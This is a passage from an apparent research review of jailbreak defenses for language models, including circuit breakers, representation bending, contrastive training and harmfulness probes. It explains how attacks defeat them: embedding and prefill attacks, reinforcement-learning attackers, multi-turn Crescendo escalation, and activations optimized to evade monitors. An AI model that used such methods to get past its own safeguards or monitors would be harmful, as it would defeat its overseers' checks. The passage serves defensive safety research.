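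The refusal directions in fail-closed alignment are independent in the sense that removing some leaves the others working, but they may still all respond to the same signs of harm. Coalson and Hong read the PAIR attacks that still succeeded and found that the model had apparently failed to recognize the harm behind the rewording. Adding more refusal mechanisms would not help if none of them responds to the request.

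HARC may make this problem worse for some attacks. Tying refusal to harmfulness helps against attacks that suppress only refusal, but an attack that makes a request look harmless could lower both signals. The training losses on the answer are meant to give the model a second chance to refuse.

Prefill attacks get past redundancy in a different way, because they leave the refusal signals in the prompt unchanged. After fail-closed alignment, they still succeeded 83.5–87.5% of the time on Llama 3 8B, close to the 83.7% that Xie and colleagues measured after random removal alone. On Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, they succeeded at most 5.5% of the time. A model can therefore learn to recover during its answer without being trained specifically to do so, but a defender can't count on it.

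The CodeAttack results are harder to explain. On Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that the attack suppressed both harmfulness and refusal, so redundancy should not have helped. Yet random removal alone cut the attack's success rate on the closely related Llama 3 8B from 87.1% to 5.2%. With the main signal missing during training, the model may have learned to respond to weaker signs of harm that CodeAttack does not hide, or it may simply have learned to refuse requests in an unusual format. Testing the retrained model on harmless requests similarly disguised as code would help distinguish these explanations.

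## Circuit breakers under stronger attacks

The defenses in the previous section all aim to keep a model refusing under attack. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) assumed that attackers will sometimes get past refusal whatever the defender does. Their method, circuit breaking, targets the activations that a model uses to write a harmful answer. If an attacker gets the model to comply, the answer should turn into nonsense.

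### How the training works

The defender keeps a frozen copy of the original model and retrains a second copy on two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound risky and, for Llama 3, examples of refusal.

For harmful text $x_s$, the loss is

$$L_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s),\, h'(x_s))\big)$$

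where $h$ is the original model's activation and $h'$ is the activation of the model in training. The loss reaches zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. Zou and colleagues call this representation rerouting. For text $x_r$ from the retain set, a second loss keeps the two activations close together:

$$L_r = \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r) \rVert_2$$

At step $t$ of $T$, training minimizes

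$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right) L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_r$$

so it concentrates on scrambling harmful activations at first and gives both losses equal weight by the end. The researchers applied the losses at layers 10 and 20, and training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

Circuit-breaker training is harder with a model that reliably refuses, because a harmful request may produce only the activations of a refusal. The researchers therefore included harmful answers without the requests in the training data, which put the model into the state they wanted to scramble.

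### Why it might stop unseen attacks

Zou and colleagues argue that the activations that produce a harmful answer do not depend on which attack elicited it. If so, a defender needs examples of harmful answers but not of every prompt that could produce them. They add that an attacker has to keep control of the model throughout an answer, which the defense can interrupt at any token.

The argument assumes that harmful answers must come from activations like those in the circuit breaker set. Training can't guarantee this, because the loss doesn't constrain activations that the training text never produced. The same weights also process harmful and harmless text, so the retrained model has to distinguish the two to scramble its activations only on harmful text. In effect, training builds a harmfulness detector into the model and connects it to a scrambler, so an attack that doesn't set off the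 detector should get a normal answer.

In one comparison that fits this description, Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same two sets of text and stopped the answer whenever a probe flagged a token. They matched the probes to the circuit breaker's refusal rate on harmless requests. Across five tests on Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network probe, and 3.1% with circuit breakers. Simple detection therefore achieved most of the reduction, although none of these attacks was optimized against the probes.

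The training text also mattered. When the researchers trained separate models on single categories of harm, each model resisted requests from its own category well, but its resistance to other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the one it was trained on. The defense therefore needs training examples close to what attackers will ask for, even though it may not need examples of the attacks themselves.

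### The original results

These are the attack success rates that Zou and colleagues reported before and after retraining:

| Attack | Llama 3 8B before | After | Mistral 7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Prefill | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Embedding attack | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
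| Altered activations | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

Scores on general ability tests hardly changed. The prefill result is impressive because prefill attacks still succeeded more than 80% of the time on Llama 3 8B after fail-closed alignment. Circuit breakers probably do better because they act on the answer itself, so they can interrupt it after it has begun.

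The method also worked beyond text. In a model that accepts images, attacks using adversarial images produced harmful answers 14.3% of the time, down from 91.0% before retraining. In a model that calls software tools, forcing it to begin a harmful call succeeded 14% of the time, down from 82%.

Zou and colleagues checked the mechanism by giving the original and retrained Llama 3 the opening words of a harmful answer. From layer 10 onwards, the cosine similarity between the two models' activations changed sharply before either model generated any text. The circuit breaker worked as intended on this example, but the example doesn't explain what happens when an attack succeeds.

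### More refusals and the first breaks

Within days of the models' release, the research group Confirm Labs tested the Llama 3 version on harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones. The model refused 38.5% of them, compared with 4% for the original. On ordinary user requests, refusals rose only from 5.5% to 9%, much like the increase from 2.2% to 6.2% that Zou and colleagues had reported. The first test measures behavior closer to a harmfulness detector's decision boundary.

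Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, later found the same problem on another set of harmless requests that look suspicious. The original Llama 3 answered 92.0% of them, and the released circuit-breaker model answered 52.4%. But a circuit-breaker model they trained on different data answered 89.2%. The extra refusals are therefore avoidable, though they still complicate the original results, because a detector with a lower threshold catches more attacks even if it is no better at recognizing harm.

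Confirm Labs also attacked the model with white-box access. Attack searches usually try to make a model begin with a standard agreeable phrase, but Confirm Labs succeeded by searching for a different opening. They tested this on only one request and it took a few tries, so it is weak evidence of how often the defense fails. A second attack searched for prompts that made the model's activations resemble those of a version trained to comply. It broke the defense easily, even though the final input was ordinary text. However, the activations only guided the search, and an optimized prompt may produce activations that match the target only loosely, so the success doesn't show which internal route the model used.

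### Embedding attacks that always succeed

Zou and colleagues reported that embedding attacks succeeded only 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these figures suspicious because white-box attacks that can choose the input vectors freely usually reach a 100% success rate. They changed the optimization method and the search's starting point, which raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7% without extra compute. When they also generated 20 answers per request during the search, the attack succeeded on every request against both models.

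This break mainly shows that the original evaluation was a weak test. The same attack succeeded 100% of the time on three models without circuit breakers, so it can't distinguish a defended model from an undefended one. It also provides no evidence about internal routes, since Schwinn and Geisler recorded only the models' answers. They acknowledge that the attack is unrealistic against a model whose weights are secret. They recommend it as a sanity check because, if a defense appears to withstand unlimited changes to the model's input vectors, the attack was probably poorly optimized.

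The 100% success rate may also overstate how harmful some of the answers were. Schwinn and Geisler used the automated judge from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* that this judge often classifies an answer as harmful because of its opening, even if the rest is incoherent, which is the kind of answer a circuit breaker should produce. In their embedding attacks on the Llama 3 circuit-breaker model, the success rate was 90% with the HarmBench judge and 29% with StrongREJECT, a judge that scores how harmful the whole answer is.

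Schwinn and Geisler read 20 of the answers their judge had marked as harmful and disagreed with only one. The gap between the judges therefore casts more doubt on the exact figure than on whether the attack broke the defense.

### What monitors read during a successful attack

Bailey and colleagues used StrongREJECT and still got the Llama 3 circuit-breaker model to give harmful answers to 95% of test requests. They also used a white-box embedding attack, but a single set of added vectors had to work on every request, including requests not used in the search for those vectors. They attribute their success to optimizing for a long harmful answer, whereas Zou and colleagues optimized only for an agreeable beginning.

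They then trained harmfulness probes and out-of-distribution detectors on the circuit-breaker model to find out where the defense had failed. The attack was not designed to evade any of these monitors. Monitors generally caught attacks of this kind on the original Llama 3, but on the circuit-breaker model many had low recall, often 0%, at a 1% false positive rate.

This is the best evidence that circuit breakers push attacks onto a different internal route, because the attacker's goal was the same for both models and only the defense differed. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the attack had to evade the harmfulness detector implicit in the retrained model, and that this also let it evade the separate monitors. If so, the attack is a bypass, because the harmful answer came from activations the circuit breaker did not cover. They observed something similar in a model with latent adversarial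 training.

An out-of-distribution detector that read the end of the prompt did much better on the circuit-breaker model than on the original. The attack had apparently produced activations unlike those for either openly harmful or ordinary requests. Probes that read the answer's tokens also still caught the attack, though their scores had moved much closer to those for harmless text. Some sign of harm was therefore still detectable while the model wrote the answer, but it was not enough to trigger effective scrambling.

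The low readings may have a less interesting explanation, which is that the probes learned to recognize scrambled activations instead of harm. Bailey and colleagues trained them on the retrained model, whose activations on openly harmful text are scrambled. A successful attack has to leave the answer coherent, so it can't have caused much scrambling, and such a probe would give it a low score whatever route it took. Testing probes from the original model would help check this explanation, because the retain loss keeps the two models' activations similar on ordinary text. Researchers could also move the activations at the end of the prompt back to their usual values for harmful requests and check whether the scrambling returns.

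### Prompts scored on the harm they cause

In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) showed that text prompts could defeat circuit breakers too, although the researchers used white-box access to search for the prompts.

Geisler and colleagues kept GCG's search procedure but, instead of seeking one fixed opening phrase, looked for the prompt $x$ whose answers are most harmful on average:

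$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\text{harm}(y)\big]$$

Here $y$ is an answer the model might give to $x$, and a second language model rates how harmful it is. The search generates several answers at each step, then changes the prompt to make the more harmful ones likelier and the less harmful ones less likely. GCG's success rate on the Llama 3 circuit-breaker model rose from 2% to 50%.

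On Llama 2 and Llama 3 without circuit breakers, the new goal only about doubled the success rate. The much larger increase on the defended model suggests that the old goal was poorly suited to that model. A circuit-breaker model can begin with the agreeable phrase and then become incoherent, so a search that rewards the phrase may stop improving at the point where the defense takes effect. Zou and colleagues' low figure for GCG was therefore at least partly due to a weak test. Geisler and colleagues did not compare internal activations, so their attack may or may not have used the internal route that Bailey and colleagues found.

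The 50% is also uncertain. Simko and colleagues ran the same attack once on each of 80 requests and measured success rates of 13.75% with the HarmBench judge and 3.75% with StrongREJECT. They describe many of the successful answers as stuttering toward the end and mostly unusable. The circuit breaker may have weakened these answers without blocking them, which a count of successes can't show.

### Twelve defenses and an attacker that learns

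In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench requests, with prompts made of ordinary text. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking language model, which proposes prompts, receives a score for how well each one works, and has its weights updated so that it proposes better ones. This doesn't require access to the target's activations or gradients. The researchers also checked attacks scored as successful by hand to rule out any that hadn't actually worked.

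Circuit breakers were the only one of their 12 defenses that targeted activations. For the others, they chose whichever attack they expected to work best, including a search that keeps modifying its most successful prompts:

| Type of defense | Defense | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or markers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Added instructions or markers | RPO | 98% |
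| Retraining | Circuit breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Retraining | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

The tests differ between defenses, so the table is not a ranking. Circuit breakers and RPO mainly target jailbreaks, while most of the others target prompt injection.

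Attacks on MELON succeeded mostly because of a stronger search, and less because the attacker knew the defense. MELON runs the model a second time on an unrelated task and raises an alarm if the model repeats the same actions, since those actions must then come from instructions hidden in the material it was reading. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this check and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

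Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected group of tests, the participants together broke every case, while the automated search broke 69%.

Nasr and colleagues' explanation for why circuit breakers failed is less convincing. They group the method with defenses that train on existing attacks, and compare it to image classifiers that learn to resist only the perturbations used in training. But Zou and colleagues trained on harmful text, not on GCG or any other optimized attack. The closer similarity might be that both kinds of training rely on a fixed sample, of attacks in one case and harmful answers in the other. Nasr and colleagues' 100% attack success rate shows that text prompts can defeat circuit breakers, but they report no activation measurements, so it is unclear whether the prompts suppress the harmfulness signal or bypass it.

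Some papers still repeat the original claim that circuit breakers generalize, despite these results. For example, *JPU* (2026), which proposes another jailbreak defense, describes them as a generalized defense against diverse attacks.

### Representation bending

Several successors keep the idea of moving harmful activations but change where they go. Yousefpour and colleagues proposed RepBend, which combines four terms:

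$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_s\rVert_2 - \alpha \lVert v_u\rVert_2 - \beta\, \overline{\cos}(A_u) + \gamma\, \text{KL}(M \,\Vert\, M')$$

The vectors $v_s$ and $v_u$ are the changes in activations on safe and unsafe text, respectively, between the original model $M$ and the retrained model $M'$. The first term keeps safe activations in place, and the second pushes unsafe ones away. $\overline{\cos}(A_u)$ is the average similarity between the new activations for different unsafe requests, so the third term aligns them in one direction, which should make the model refuse consistently. The last term penalizes changes in the model's word probabilities on safe text.

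RepBend lowered the average success rate across eight kinds of attack from 60.6% to 3.3% on Mistral and from 34.0% to 3.1% on Llama 3. The released circuit-breaker models averaged 11.7% and 8.0%, respectively. Embedding attacks on Mistral succeeded 2.5% of the time against RepBend and 21.7% against circuit breakers.

Five of the eight tests used plain harmful requests, existing jailbreak prompts or requests reworded by another model. The other three were GCG, prefill and embedding attacks. The tests are varied, but none was designed around RepBend's loss, and Schwinn and Geisler had already shown that a poorly optimized embedding attack can easily make a defense look strong. Yousefpour and colleagues found that further training on unsafe data restores the harmful behavior, so RepBend does not protect a model whose weights an attacker can retrain.

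Simko and colleagues retested the released Llama 3 version with six settings of an embedding attack and kept the most harmful result for each request. The attack succeeded on 73% of requests according to HarmBench and 39% according to StrongREJECT, far above the 3.3% in the original evaluation. They also found that RepBend had damaged the model's other abilities, with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, falling from 75% to 49%. Yousefpour and colleagues had reported that the average over eight ability tests, including GSM8K, fell by only 1.2 points. The GSM8K drop alone would lower that average by more than 3 points unless other scores rose, so the two evaluations seem to disagree.

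The second term in the loss may be part of the problem, because it rewards moving unsafe activations farther away without limit. The circuit breaker loss stops pushing once the activations are perpendicular to the original model's.

### Separating harmful and harmless activations

Simko and colleagues proposed a method based on contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar inputs close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Their losses for one harmful and one harmless example are

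$$L_h = \max\big(0,\; d(h'_h, \bar h') - d(h'_h, h_h) + m_h\big)$$

$$L_b = \max\big(0,\; d(h'_b, h_b) - d(h'_b, \bar h') + m_b\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance, the subscripts $h$ and $b$ stand for harmful and benign text, primes mark the retrained model, and $\bar h'$ is the average of its harmful activations. The first loss requires a harmful activation to be closer to that average than to its own original position, by a margin $m_h$. The second requires a harmless activation to be closer to its original position than to the harmful average, by a margin $m_b$. Neither circuit breakers nor RepBend directly separates the new harmful activations from the new harmless ones.

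A second version also uses adversarial training. Much as in latent adversarial training, a small network inserted at a random layer learns to alter activations so that the model gives harmful answers. The defender then trains on these altered activations, which cover more harmful states than the model's responses to plain requests do.

Simko and colleagues compared the defenses on Llama 3 8B. REINFORCE-GCG is the prompt attack of Geisler and colleagues:

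| Defense | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench | REINFORCE-GCG, StrongREJECT | Embedding, HarmBench | Embedding, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 40.0% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 3.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 6.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Contrastive | 0% | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Contrastive with adversarial training | 3.8% | 2.5% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

The ability tests showed almost no loss. As scored by StrongREJECT, the contrastive method clearly improved on circuit breakers against embedding attacks, but these attacks covered only 41 requests, so 4.9% means two successes and 12.2% means five. Whether circuit breakers or RepBend did better depended on how the attacker configured the search, so a study that used only one setting could have found either defense clearly better. With one setting, attacks succeeded 20% of the time on RepBend and 2% on circuit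 breakers. With another, they succeeded 2% of the time on RepBend and 12% on circuit breakers.

This evaluation was stronger than RepBend's but left out the most damaging attacks on circuit breakers. Its embedding attack was a variant of the one in Zou and colleagues' paper. Measured by StrongREJECT, it succeeded on 29% of requests to the circuit-breaker model, whereas Bailey and colleagues had reached 95%. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack came later. The contrastive method was also less effective on Mistral.

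Simko and colleagues measured how far each defense's internal changes carry over to unfamiliar versions of a request. They altered the capitalization of harmful requests and answers and translated them into five languages. They then divided how far the defense had moved the activations for each altered version by how far it had moved them for the original, and kept the lowest ratio for each request. A value near 1 means the defense affects every version about equally, while a value near 0 means it hardly affects at least one of them.

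Measured by cosine distance, the average ratio was 0.49 for circuit breakers, 0.64 for RepBend and 0.70 for the contrastive method with adversarial training. Circuit breakers moved activations only about half as far for the least affected version of a typical request, even though nobody had optimized these versions to evade the defense. The ratio is not a success rate, because a smaller movement may still be enough to ruin an answer. But it suggests that the activations behind a harmful answer depend on how the text is written. Zou and colleagues assumed they would not when they argued that the defense was general.

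## Jailbreaks that the model represents as benign

Most of the attacks that broke circuit breakers searched for inputs using either the model's weights or a second model trained to attack it. People with only chat access can also break circuit breakers by spreading a harmful request over several turns. They can't see the model's activations, so if their attacks bypass the defense internally, that effect is unintended.

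### Human attackers

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced attackers try 240 harmful requests on defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Up to three people could attempt each request, with up to 30 minutes each. They could converse with the model but could not write the start of its answers. An attack counted only if human reviewers and an automated judge agreed it had worked.

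The researchers also ran six automated attacks, each confined to a single turn, and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded:

| Defense | Six automated attacks combined | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa, which trains the model to refuse partway through an answer | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Two of the automated attacks had white-box access, which the humans lacked. Successful human attacks on the circuit-breaker model took 13.9 minutes on average. Across all the defenses, about 92% of successful attacks needed more than one turn.

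The automated attacks also did not reliably show which defense was stronger. They made circuit breakers and latent adversarial training look about equally good, but the humans broke latent adversarial training far more often. The humans also succeeded on 70.4% of requests to Cygnet, a proprietary model with circuit breaking. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated prompt attacks.

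Li, Han and colleagues caution against comparing the human and automated rates too closely, because the two kinds of attacker worked under different limits. They also did not restrict any of the humans to a single turn, so the study doesn't show how much of the human advantage came from using multiple turns and how much from human ingenuity. They did not record what happened inside the models.

### Crescendo

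Crescendo is a multi-turn attack that Russinovich and colleagues introduced in 2024. The attacker starts with a harmless question and builds on the model's replies, moving slightly closer to the goal each time, so no single message has to look harmful.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) automated Crescendo with a second language model, which could take up to ten turns and backtrack when the target refused. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful requests. The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original Llama 3 8B and 54.2% of the time against the circuit-breaker version. Zou and colleagues had measured an average success rate of 3.8% against the circuit-breaker model for attacks it had not seen in training, nearly all of them single-turn.

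The two studies used different requests and judges, so it is safer to compare how much the defense reduced attack success in each. Circuit breakers cut the average success rate in the original evaluation by nine tenths. They cut Crescendo's success rate by about a sixth, and most of that reduction came from two of the ten requests.

Other models have a similar gap between single-turn and multi-turn safety. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested four models on which a single-turn attack never succeeded. When the attacker split each request over several turns, the success rate ranged from 5.0% to 75.7%, even with a monitor on the conversation.

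### How earlier turns change the answer's activations

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their automated judge's verdicts did not always match their definition of a successful jailbreak. So for the internal analysis, they ran five Crescendo attacks by hand against the circuit-breaker model and checked the answers themselves. The same five conversations also jailbroke the original model.

The probes were small neural networks trained to label each token of an answer as harmful or benign. Their training data, which Zou and colleagues had used to build the circuit breakers, contained 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompt-answer pairs, all treated as single-turn examples. On held-out data, the probes were 99.7% accurate for the original model and 99.9% accurate for the circuit-breaker model.

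The researchers then took the final, harmful answer from each Crescendo conversation and kept its wording fixed while changing how much of the conversation came before it. If $p_i$ is the user's message at turn $i$ of $n$ and $r_i$ is the model's reply, the input with the last $k$ turns is

$$x_k = p_{n-k+1} \circ r_{n-k+1} \circ \dots \circ p_n \circ r_n$$

where $\circ$ joins pieces of text. For each $k$, they measured the share of tokens in $r_n$ that the probe called harmful.

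In both models, the share of the answer's tokens that the probes called harmful tended to fall as the researchers added earlier turns, usually dropping sharply with the first. The exception was a conversation about modifying a firearm, which may have been unlike the harmful examples in the training data. With the full conversation included, the probes called most of the answer's tokens benign. When the researchers replaced the conversation with an open request for the same content, the harmful share rose substantially in every case. The answer's words were identical throughout, so the difference must have come from the text before them.

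The researchers ran two further tests to see which part of the conversation mattered. In one, they put everything before the final answer into a single user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own. The probe results were nearly identical, and four of the five attacks still worked on the circuit-breaker model, so the content of the conversation seems to matter much more than its division into turns. In the other test, they blocked the final answer's attention to the model's earlier replies. This raised the harmful share in some conversations but had little effect in others, where the user's questions probably mattered most.

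Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message contains too little sign of harm to move the model's activations out of the benign region. The model keeps answering, and by the last turn it has all the context it needs to produce the harmful content while still representing that content as benign. If so, Crescendo bypasses the circuit breaker, which acts only on activations resembling those of openly harmful text.

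### How far this evidence goes

The internal analysis covers five conversations, one kind of attack and two closely related 8-billion-parameter models. The probes' near-perfect accuracy probably overstates how well they would work on new answers. The researchers appear to have split the data by token, so the test set probably contained tokens from the same answers the probes had trained on.

The probe trained on the original model showed the same trend as the one trained on the circuit-breaker model. The original model doesn't scramble its activations, so the trend probably isn't explained by a probe detecting scrambling instead of harm, which was also a concern with the monitors that Bailey and colleagues tested. A harder problem is that the probes were trained only on single-turn examples, so any long conversation might push their scores towards "benign". Bullwinkel and colleagues don't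 report a control in which an unrelated conversation precedes the same harmful answer, but they acknowledge that the probes may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness.

The experiments show that context changes the activations. The evidence that this change causes the circuit breaker to fail is only correlational, because nobody moved the activations back to the harmful region to see whether the scrambling returned.

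*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better causal evidence that the conversation affects whether the model complies. The researchers kept the final question of a multi-turn attack fixed and altered the earlier turns. The model complied less often when they shuffled those turns, removed some of them or inserted a refusal. They also measured activation along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B. It fell from 2.35 for an open request to 0.13 after one turn of their own attack, but stayed clearly positive under two other multi-turn attacks.

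In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) ran Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks on three models and measured activations at the end of the user's messages. Harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from harmless ones as they went on. The researchers infer that these attacks do not work by suppressing the model's representation of harm, which seems to contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues.

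The two findings may be compatible. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the answer's tokens with probes trained on single-turn data, while Husieva and Alvarez got their best results from directions computed on multi-turn attacks and found directions computed from single requests less reliable. The model could therefore still represent the harm along directions that a single-turn probe doesn't cover. The multi-turn directions also differed between attacks, so a defender who computed one from Crescendo might miss another attack.

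Husieva and Alvarez may, however, have made harmful and harmless requests too easy to tell apart. Their test set combined requests chosen for being very harmful with questions such as why Napoleon invaded Russia. A direction that tracked sensitive topics rather than harm could have separated these quite well.

### When context changes what a word represents

Context can also hide harm within a single prompt. Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) studied this in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*. In their prompts, the text around an ordinary word causes the model to treat the word as if it had a harmful meaning. The answers averaged 88% of the maximum harmfulness score on Llama 3 8B and 31% on GPT-4o.

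The researchers tested what the word represented at each layer by copying its activation into a separate prompt that makes the model name what the activation encodes. They averaged the results over 29 harmful requests that had got past refusal in Llama 3 8B. The activation mostly decoded to the word's ordinary meaning in early layers and increasingly to the harmful meaning in later ones. The ordinary meaning still dominated at layer 12, where Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction has its strongest effect in this model. This is roughly the reverse of the attacks on image classifiers, in which early layers often retained the true class after the final answer had changed.

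One of two explanations Yona and colleagues offer is that the model may check for harm before the harmful meaning has formed. The design of transformers makes this plausible, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. If the layers around layer 12 determine whether the model refuses, a meaning that forms in later layers can't affect that decision until the model has started to write.

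The other explanation is that the word's activation mixes both meanings, with enough of the harmful one to shape the answer but too little to trigger refusal. In support of this, the researchers found that larger Gemma 3 models refused more often when the context made the harmful meaning stronger.

The layer analysis doesn't show which explanation is right, because it covered only successful attacks, and the meaning might shift at the same layers when the model refuses. A more direct test would be to insert the harmful meaning at an early layer and check whether refusal returns. A probe on a later layer might catch these prompts, but Yona and colleagues did not test any activation-based defenses.

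### Bypass without a search against the defense

A defense can push attackers to another internal route by making the usual one harder to use. The embedding attacks of Bailey and colleagues gave some evidence that circuit breakers had done this. But Crescendo seems to use a route that already existed. Russinovich and colleagues published the attack in April 2024, two months before circuit breakers appeared, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that earlier turns made the harmful answer look more benign in the original model too.

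Crescendo does adapt to the defense in one way, by discarding failed attempts. The automated version backs up after a refusal, and the researchers developed their five manual conversations against the circuit-breaker model. This selection favors conversations that don't trigger the defense, even if nobody looks at the activations.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, provide a cleaner test, because their attacks never encountered the detector at all. They used GradSafe, which reads gradients instead of activations. It computes how the model's weights would have to change to make an agreeable reply more likely, then compares that change with the average for known harmful requests:

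$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is low when an agreeable reply to $x$ is likely, $\theta$ is a selected subset of the weights, and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average gradient for harmful requests.

The researchers compared attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with 2,000 real conversations between users and a chatbot. When GradSafe scored each user message separately, it distinguished the human attacks collected by Li, Han and colleagues from the real conversations with an AUC of 0.81. For 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance. When GradSafe scored three messages at a time, the AUC for Crescendo fell to 0.31, meaning that it generally rated these attacks as less harmful than ordinary use.

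Crescendo produced these low scores without being optimized against GradSafe. But the detector was given only the user's messages, and the harmful content usually appears in the model's replies. Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies text, did even worse on the same messages, with an AUC of 0.14 when it scored them one at a time, so the problem is not specific to methods that look inside the model. The user's messages may contain little sign of harm.

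### Defenses trained on conversations

If circuit breakers fail against Crescendo because their training covered only single-turn text, then training them on conversations should help. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, added harmful multi-turn conversations to the training data for circuit breakers. They also proposed a variant, X-Boundary, with an extra loss that separates refusals from harmless requests that sound risky:

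$$L_{\text{sep}} = \max\big(0,\; \cos(h'(x_r),\, h(x_b))\big)$$

where $h'(x_r)$ is the retrained model's activation when it refuses a harmful request, and $h(x_b)$ is the original model's activation on a risky-sounding harmless request and its answer. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B, with refusal rates on two sets of harmless requests. ActorAttack is another multi-turn attack, which approaches the goal through related people and things.

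| Training on conversations | ActorAttack success | Crescendo success | Refusals, OR-Bench | Refusals, PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| Examples of refusal | 19.5% | 8.0% | 22.0% | 57.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 28.7% |

The multi-turn data clearly helped, but ordinary refusal training on similar conversations worked about as well, so the protection didn't depend on targeting activations. But X-Boundary caused far fewer unnecessary refusals. ActorAttack is a fairly easy test because the training conversations came from the same project as it did. Crescendo is a better test of whether the training generalizes.

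*MultiBreak* (2026), a later collection of multi-turn attacks, gives an independent measure of attack success. With one attempt per request, the attacks succeeded 62.1% of the time on undefended Llama 3.1 8B, 18.1% with X-Boundary, and 24.0% with NBF, a filter that tracks how a conversation drifts towards harm. An attacker who could retry would presumably succeed more often against both defenses.

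Most of the other multi-turn defenses reviewed in *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) train on example conversations or preferred answers without targeting activations. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) instead tests learned adapters that modify the model internally as it runs. One type of adapter raised the share of multi-turn attacks that the model resisted by about 15 percentage points, and another raised it by about 30. Steering the model along an ordinary refusal direction worked reasonably well against single-turn attacks but not against multi-turn ones.

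Detectors can also track change over a conversation. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which aims to stop AI agents from leaking private information, trains probes on how activations change from one turn to the next. These probes might detect gradual drift that isn't visible in any single message. But using multi-turn data doesn't necessarily improve detection. In a small pilot with 20 attacks, GradSafe's AUC was 0.78 with its original reference and 0.75 with one that Sheta and colleagues rebuilt from multi-turn examples.

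A detector could instead examine the model's representations as it writes the answer. *TrajGuard* (2026) found that jailbreaks often look benign at the end of the prompt, then drift towards the harmful region as the model writes, and it uses this drift to detect them. Crescendo may be hard for such a detector to catch, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that even the harmful answers it produces look mostly benign.

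## Harmfulness probes and activations optimized to look benign

Bailey and colleagues gave the attacker a monitor's score and made lowering it an explicit goal, whereas Crescendo makes harmful answers look benign inside the model only as a side effect, if it does so at all. Their experiments are the most direct test of whether a language model can write a harmful answer from activations that a monitor doesn't flag as harmful.

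An activation is obfuscated if a monitor gives it a low harmfulness score even though the harm is clearly present. Obfuscation is relative to a particular monitor, so another kind of detector may still catch an activation that evades a linear probe.

### Monitors, data and scoring

The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and built two families of monitors. The first was a set of probes trained on harmful and harmless text. A mean-difference probe uses the difference between the average activations for each kind of text, logistic regression learns a flat boundary between the two kinds, and a small neural network can learn a curved one.

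The second family consisted of out-of-distribution detectors. One fits a bell-shaped distribution to the harmless activations and measures how far a new activation $x$ lies from their average $\mu$:

$$d(x)^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the harmless activations vary in each direction, so a step of a given size counts for more in directions where they vary little. The other detector is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary activations and flags any activation that fits its learned model poorly.

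The prompt monitors read only the last token of the prompt, while the answer monitors read every token the model wrote. Most monitors scored each layer separately and averaged the scores.

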